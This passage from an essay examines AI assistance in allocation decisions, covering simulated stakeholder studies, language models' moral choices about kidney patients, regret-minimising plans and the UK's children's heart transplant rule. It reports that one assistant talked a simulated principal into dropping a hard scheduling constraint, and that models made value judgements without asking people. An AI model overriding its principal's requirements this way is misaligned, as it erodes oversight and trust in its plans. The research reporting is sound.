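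The quality of the translation mattered far more than the ranking. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the weaker GPT-4o-mini cut exact results from 87.6% to 44.4% on one benchmark and from 64.3% to 9.5% on another. Correct numbers also can't fix a formulation that has the wrong structure. On the hardest set of linear problems, the system was right only 46.0% of the time even when the description included every number.

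### Requirements that people notice when they see a plan

Some requirements come to mind only when a plan violates them. A parent who asks for a later school start may not think about buses until a proposed schedule has half the city's pupils travelling at once. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied this kind of exchange using a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco. The task was to give each of ten schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules.

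Language models played 436 stakeholders, including parents, principals and transport coordinators. Each had a hidden formula that scored a schedule on the start time at one school, the largest number of pupils starting at once, and the average change from current times. Half spoke vaguely ("mornings are hard for families") and half gave precise targets. The assistant was another language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, which proposed schedules, adjusted the optimisation model and asked questions. The researchers generated 3,488 conversations across all versions of the assistant.

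With the best version, a single exchange led to the stakeholder's best possible schedule 16.7% of the time. When the researchers told the stakeholders to share everything relevant at the start, the rate rose to 26.3%. A full conversation of about six or seven turns reached 65.1%.

Part of this gain comes from having more attempts. The stakeholders could score each proposal with a tool that showed when they had reached the best possible schedule, and the study recorded the best proposal from any point in the conversation. Real parents have no such tool. Still, sharing everything at the start scored low, which suggests that a longer first message is a poor substitute for seeing a draft.

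The assistant's design also mattered. One version, which could write its own code, offered a simulated principal the option of leaving some schools without a start time. The principal agreed, and the assistant exempted one school from the rule that every school must have one. The best version could make only four kinds of change, such as fixing a school's start time or capping the average disruption, so it could not make that mistake. When the principal's wishes were incompatible, it reported this and suggested which to relax.

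Switching from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5 did not improve the best version. Its success rate went from 65.1% to 63.3%, perhaps because the researchers had written its instructions for the older model. The same switch raised the success rate of a general-purpose chatbot with no special instructions or tools from 31.4% to 44.7%. Developers have since released models stronger than GPT-5.

In each conversation, the assistant tried to please one stakeholder, but a school district can adopt only one schedule. Even if an assistant found every parent's favourite schedule, the district would still have to choose among them.

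### When the model supplies the judgement

The number of courses district C can deliver is a fact that a language model can get by asking a clinic manager. Choosing λ requires a value judgement, so a model that sets it without asking has taken over part of the director's job. Its judgement may also differ from the one people would have made.

The study behind September 2026 news reports on AI and transplant decisions did not set out to test doctors. Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Penn State University's account of the research, describes the people in it as having "no specified medical training". The news reports, however, suggested that AI models and doctors disagree about who should get a transplant. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026), for example, described chatbots' decisions as less nuanced than doctors'.

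In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choices between imaginary patients that people had faced in three earlier studies, including those by Freedman and colleagues and by Boerstler and colleagues. They tested nine models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have stronger successors.

In one experiment, models chose which patient in each of 14 pairs should come first. The patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, and each model answered the whole set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with people in favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but their choices about dependents were less predictable. When only the number of dependents differed, most people chose the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer.

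Answers also varied much more among people than within a single model. About 17% of people's answers differed from the majority answer, while only 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers differed from its most common one. An agency that relied on one model would therefore apply the same contested priority to almost every patient.

Another experiment used the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. The models agreed with the human participants on which two patients should rank highest and which two lowest. For the four patients in between, people tended to put age before drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Some models relied almost entirely on one characteristic. Both DeepSeek models almost always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 almost always chose the lighter drinker.

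These priorities could depend on technical settings that few officials would recognise as moral choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when the conversation included their previous answers, and reversed the order when it did not.

The researchers then let the models flip a coin instead of choosing. People often took this option, but the models rarely did. Changing the option to "I need more information" made little difference, and most models still chose without asking.

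A model's answer is not wrong just because most survey participants disagree with it, since they might have poor reasons. But an agency has to be able to say whose priorities it is using, and saying that they are a chatbot's is a weak answer.

Further training made the models' choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best one, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same choices (77.6%). When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their flips were on choices where the person had made a decision.

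### What simulated users leave out

Ge, Sadeghi, Drossman and their colleagues all tested their systems on simulated users, which makes the experiments cheap and repeatable. Drossman and colleagues spent $800 on thousands of conversations, and anyone with a new assistant can test it on the same 436 stakeholders. But each simulation leaves out some of the difficulty of talking to real people.

Unlike OR-Clarify's simulated user, a real director may not know how many courses C can deliver, and may guess instead of referring the model to the clinic manager. The benchmark's scoring also deliberately gives no credit for a broad question such as "Who might this plan leave out?", though that could be the most useful question to ask a nurse who knows about the seasonal workers in district B.

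SAILOR's simulated user is even more helpful. If the system asks whether a cost is above or below 50, the user answers and then gives the exact figure. Real people may give a rough figure, use the wrong units or refuse to answer, so SAILOR's low question counts probably would not hold for them.

The simulated stakeholders in San Francisco had fixed priorities from the start, even if they took time to express them. Real people may form their priorities while answering, as Slovic's experiments suggest, and a model that offers three suggested answers could influence those priorities. None of these tests can detect that influence, because their correct answers are set before the conversation begins.

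Language models are also poor at imitating particular people. Dickerson and colleagues showed eight models 20 kidney choices by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. The models were right 51% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A decision tree trained on the same 20 choices reached 77%, and a small neural network 82%. An agency should therefore not ask a language model to play the health officer for C and treat the replies as the officer's views.

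A trial with real officials would need different measures, such as how many questions they answer before giving up, how often two people in the same agency give conflicting answers, and whether they notice a false assumption in the model's summary. The last seems to deserve particular attention, because the simulated principal agreed to leave schools without a start time.

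## What should be done when the missing information cannot be settled?

Some missing information cannot be obtained, however well a person or a language model asks for it. Suppose the health agency's director had been less sure how to weigh deaths against cases, and after several interviews would say only that one averted death is worth between 5 and 20 averted cases. The allocation changes at λ values of about 9.3 and 10, which both fall inside that range. Depending on the value chosen, the solver could therefore send all 1,000 courses to A or none of them, and another interview might not help.

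### Is there a right number to find?

Several philosophers doubt that a true value of λ always exists, though the analyst might assume that the director has one between 5 and 20 but cannot report it precisely.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), imagines three children arguing over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one is too poor to have any other toys, and one made it. Sen thinks each has a serious claim and that impartial people could disagree about which is strongest. The result is an incomplete ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The agency can still use such an ordering to make some decisions. For example, averting 5 more deaths but 20 fewer cases is an improvement at every λ from 5 to 20, so the director can accept that trade without knowing λ.

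In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguishes a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. If a donkey cannot tell which of two haystacks is better, both are maximal, and starving between them is the worst choice available. On this view, an algorithm that has to produce an allocation may pick any maximal one, but nobody should call the result optimal. Sen also separates rankings that more thought or information might complete from those that nobody can complete, and another interview is justified only for the first kind.

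Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, in which case they are "on a par". Suppose the director cannot choose between giving everything to A, which averts 200 cases and 5 deaths, and the plan for fewest deaths, which averts 76 cases and 18 deaths. If the plans were equal, one more averted case would make the first plan better. But a director offered 201 cases will probably be just as torn, so the plans were not equal. Software that recorded them as tied might then choose a plan because of a trivial difference. In Chang's view, a person facing such a choice can commit to one option, which a solver cannot do for the director.

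John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) offers another explanation, that "worse than" is vague. Perhaps no exact number of cases is as bad as a death, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. It would be true that a death is worse than 5 cases, false that it is worse than 20, and neither true nor false for some numbers in between. An agency could then reasonably choose a number in that range and apply it to everyone, as the law sets adulthood at 18.

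An analyst can represent all three views with the same range of λ, so the same comparisons are settled under each. The views differ on what the agency is doing when it decides the remaining comparisons.

### The case for a complete ranking

Many economists would reply that the agency has a complete ranking even if the director cannot state it. If it gives everything to A, it acts as if λ were at most 9.33. A weaker claim is that a forced choice creates a ranking where there was none, and that this is useful because the agency will face similar choices again.

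Consistency has a measurable benefit. Suppose the agency gets 1,000 courses in spring and another 1,000 in autumn, for new patients with the same needs. If it gives the spring courses to A and then allocates the autumn courses by the plan for fewest deaths, it averts 276 cases and 23 deaths over the year. Giving A 1,115 courses and B 885 over the year would avert 276.1 cases and about 23.3 deaths. The gain is small here, but it requires no additional courses.

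The stronger claim that choices reveal a ranking people already had is less convincing, because people in Boerstler and colleagues' study did not always choose the same kidney patient when they saw a hard pair again. An agency can adopt λ = 10 as a policy and benefit from consistency without claiming that people's choices revealed that value.

An agency that refuses to put a number on the trade-off between cases and deaths can end up with a worse plan than it started with, even if no single switch is a clear mistake. For example, it could start with the plan that averts 201 cases and 5 deaths, switch to the plan with the fewest deaths, and then switch to one that averts 200 cases and 5 deaths. Keeping a record of rejected options prevents this.

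### Discarding plans and showing the rest

The analyst can usually eliminate most plans without a value for λ. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well on every outcome and better on at least one. Taking three courses from C and giving two to B and one to A leaves the number of averted deaths unchanged and averts 0.02 more cases, so any plan that allows this exchange is dominated. Of the 241,001 ways to use all the courses, only 2,599 remain. In each of them, either C gets at most two courses or B has at most one eligible person left untreated.

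The remaining plans form the trade-off frontier, where the agency can avert more deaths only by averting fewer cases. The director can look at a few of these plans instead of answering questions about λ.

| Courses for A | Courses for B | Courses for C | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 5 |
| 700 | 300 | 0 | 158 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 600 | 0 | 116 | 14 |
| 200 | 600 | 200 | 96 | 16 |
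| 0 | 600 | 400 | 76 | 18 |

Whether one plan dominates another depends on which outcomes are listed and how accurate the estimates are. If 100 courses in C averted 10.7 cases instead of 10, the exchange would no longer help. Equal coverage is dominated only because the table omits the gap in coverage between districts. The analyst should not discard a plan over a difference of 0.02 cases, especially if somebody might have a reason for preferring it.

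### Minimising the greatest regret

If the director still cannot pick a point on the frontier, the analyst can look for the minimax-regret plan, which is the one whose greatest regret across the range of λ is smallest. A plan's regret at a given λ is the value of the best plan at that λ minus the plan's own value, measured in averted cases. The analyst has to check only the two ends of the range, because regret is always greatest at one of them.

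| Plan | Regret if λ = 5 | Regret if λ = 20 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0 | 136 | 136 |
| Equal coverage (A 500, B 300, C 200) | 29.5 | 68 | 68 |
| Fewest deaths (B 600, C 400) | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| Minimax regret (A 393, B 600, C 7) | 39 | 39 | 39 |

The last plan can be found by starting with all the courses in A and moving them to B or C. Each course moved to B adds 0.065 to the regret at λ = 5 and takes 0.16 off the regret at λ = 20. Each course moved to C adds 0.05 and takes off 0.10, which is a smaller reduction for each unit of regret added, so B is filled first. Once B is full, the two regrets are 39 and 40, and moving seven courses to C makes them about equal.

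The plan is cautious about λ, but it does not account for general health and leaves C's 400 eligible people, who are in the worst health, with less than a 2% chance of treatment. C's share also depends heavily on the ends of the range. C gets no courses if the upper limit is 15 instead of 20, and 105 courses if it is 25. If a director chooses 20 because it is a round number, that arbitrary choice affects how many people in C get treated.

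More strangely, minimax regret can make the agency change its plan because of an option it rejects. Suppose the agency uses this rule to choose among the first three plans in the table, and picks the one for fewest deaths. A contractor then offers a programme that would avert 240 cases and no deaths. This raises the best value at λ = 5 by 15, so the greatest regret of the plan for fewest deaths becomes 74. The greatest regret of equal coverage stays at 68, so the agency switches to equal coverage and turns down the contractor's offer.

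### Lotteries

A lottery is appropriate when people have equal claims. In *Fairness* (1990), Broome argues that if only one of them can have the good, a lottery partly satisfies each person's claim by giving them a chance of getting it. If A gets 393 courses for 1,000 people and the doctors cannot tell who would benefit most, drawing names is fairer than serving whoever arrives first.

It is less clear that the agency should draw lots between whole plans. If it tossed a coin between giving everything to A and following the plan for fewest deaths, every eligible person would have a 50% chance of treatment, and the agency could expect to avert 138 cases and 11.5 deaths. Equal coverage produces the same figures without leaving whole districts untreated. A lottery can also hide a difference that matters. A coin toss between Ana and Ben, the two patients competing for one course, would raise survival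 by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6 if Ben always got it. People who think that Ana's worse prognosis balances Ben's larger gain might accept the 2-point loss, but using a coin is not evidence that the two claims are equal.

### Reserving shares for different principles

An agency whose members hold different principles can divide the supply into categories and give each category a priority order based on a different principle. For example, a hospital might allocate some ventilators by chance of survival and others to essential workers. Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez developed the theory of such reserve systems for medical rationing in a paper on vaccines, ventilators and antiviral treatments, first circulated in 2020.

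Suppose the agency reserves 500 courses for averting deaths, 300 for averting cases and 200 for people in the worst general health. B gets 500, A gets 300 and C gets 200, which averts 110 cases and 14.5 deaths. This reserve plan is dominated, since giving A 350, B 600 and C 50 would avert the same number of deaths and one more case. But the reserve plan gives C 150 more courses while averting only one fewer case. Its greatest regret is 42.5, only about three cases more than the minimum. If the director cares at all about C's poor health, the reserve plan seems much better than the minimax plan.

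The sizes of the reserves are still value judgements. They are easier to negotiate than λ, because each side can see how many courses its principle controls, but a side with more bargaining power can get a bigger reserve.

The order in which the agency fills the categories also matters when people qualify for more than one, as Pathak and colleagues emphasise. Say a clinic has four courses, two reserved for nurses and two open to anyone, with older people first in both categories. From oldest to youngest, the applicants are two nurses, two retired teachers and two more nurses. If the clinic allocates the reserved courses first, the older nurses get them and the teachers get the open ones, which is the same result as having no reserve. If it allocates the open courses first, the older nurses get those, the younger nurses get the reserved ones, and the teachers get nothing.

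Boston's school system misunderstood how the order in which places are filled affects admissions. It gave children who lived within walking distance priority for half of each school's places. Dur, Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez (2018) found that this priority had almost no effect, largely because the system filled those places first.

### How the UK changed its rule for children's hearts

Any of these methods can produce a rule that later looks wrong, so the agency also needs a way to change it. The UK's policy on children waiting for heart transplants shows how slow such a change can be. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs organ allocation there. Its *CTAG Workplan Update* describes the aim for urgent patients as allocating hearts according to need "but also achieving good outcomes". That aim does not determine how to rank a child against an adult.

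Hearts from child donors are scarce, so older children often depend on hearts from donors aged 16 or over. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) explains that under the old rule, when such a donor had died by brain death, NHSBT offered the heart to super-urgent and urgent adults before children in either of those tiers. If the donor had died after their circulation stopped, super-urgent adults came first and super-urgent children second.

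The waiting times come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Review of Heart Transplant Allocation Data* (2025) and cover April 2022 to March 2025. The one-year outcomes come from the same organisation's *Wait List Outcomes and Post-Transplant Survival for Paediatric Heart Patients* and cover patients who joined the list between April 2018 and March 2023. Deaths include patients removed from the list because their condition had deteriorated.

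| Measure | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait, urgent | 239 days | 56 days |
| Median wait, super-urgent | 9 days | 16 days |
| Urgent patients who got a transplant within a year | 50% | 66% |
| Urgent patients who died on the list within a year | 19% | 12% |

Urgent children waited about 4.3 times as long as urgent adults, but the most urgent children did not wait longer. Among urgent children weighing under 30 kg, 25% died within a year, compared with 2% of heavier children. The heavier children, who can more easily use adult hearts, already got transplants about as often as adults. Giving children priority for adult hearts therefore helps the group at greatest risk mainly indirectly. If older children take adult hearts, more small hearts are left for younger children. The working group hoped that hearts would "cascade down" in this way.

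The problem had been known since at least 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant's *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant* reported that children on the urgent list waited more than two and a half times as long as adults. One smaller revision had followed in December 2023. According to its *Paediatric Access to Adult Donor Hearts*, NHS Blood and Transplant abolished a height rule that had restricted which non-urgent patients at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, could receive adult hearts.

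Doctors at Great Ormond Street then asked for a review of the whole sequence, and NHSBT agreed in March 2025 to set up a working group. Its members included doctors from adult and children's centres, a child and an adult who had received hearts, and the mother of another child recipient. The group concluded that the old rule might disadvantage children. It also thought the public might want children to come first, although it did not survey the public. It believed the law allowed the use of age if there was a clinical justification. Representatives of the adult centres supported a change if it would make access fairer.

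The working group considered several replacements. The easiest to introduce would have put urgent children ahead of super-urgent adults, which the group thought unfair. A proposal from Newcastle would have merged the adult and child lists and ranked patients within each tier by waiting time. Hearts would then have travelled further, with more flights and possibly more failed transplants. Ranking by waiting time also "can incentivize programs to list people early", according to a cardiologist quoted by Stanford Medicine (2024) on the American rules.

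NHSBT announced the new rule on 2 December 2026, to take effect the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that urgent children will be offered suitable hearts from adult donors before adult patients are, after pressure from children's heart doctors, families and members of parliament. The article does not say whether these children will also come before super-urgent adults. NHSBT expects children's heart transplants to rise by a third, which would be about ten more a year at the 2022 to 2025 rate. If the total number of hearts stays the same, adults will get about ten fewer transplants a year, a drop of roughly 5%.

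### Revision, stability and delay

The working group recommended modelling the proposals first and "aiming high", because changes to NHSBT's systems take a long time. Some members wanted to include the question in a wider review, and another group had recommended that the UK move to a points-based system. Lim (2025), reporting on that group's discussion, notes that such a system would need commitment from every centre. Others worried that a larger project would miss the chance to help children already waiting. Even the narrower change came 491 days after the working group's report, about twice an urgent child's median wait.

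Revising a rule whenever somebody objects also has drawbacks. Patients and doctors make plans around the rule, a change can push back someone who was about to receive an offer, and nobody can evaluate a rule that keeps changing. Frequent revision also favours groups that are good at lobbying. In this case, however, the disparity had lasted for years and grown, so waiting for a complete points system would have been hard to justify. A sensible compromise is to set review dates in advance and allow earlier changes only if a chosen measure, such as deaths on the waiting list, crosses a stated limit.

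The choice of measure matters because revised rules can help some patients and not others. A Children's Hospital of Philadelphia study of 11,637 patients found this for the American heart allocation changes of 2016 and 2018. Stanford Medicine reports that deaths among American children waiting for hearts fell, but that researchers doubt the revised rules were the cause. NHSBT should therefore separately track children under 30 kg and adults who lose their place to a child. If hearts do not pass down to the smallest children, children's transplants could rise by a third without reducing deaths in that group.
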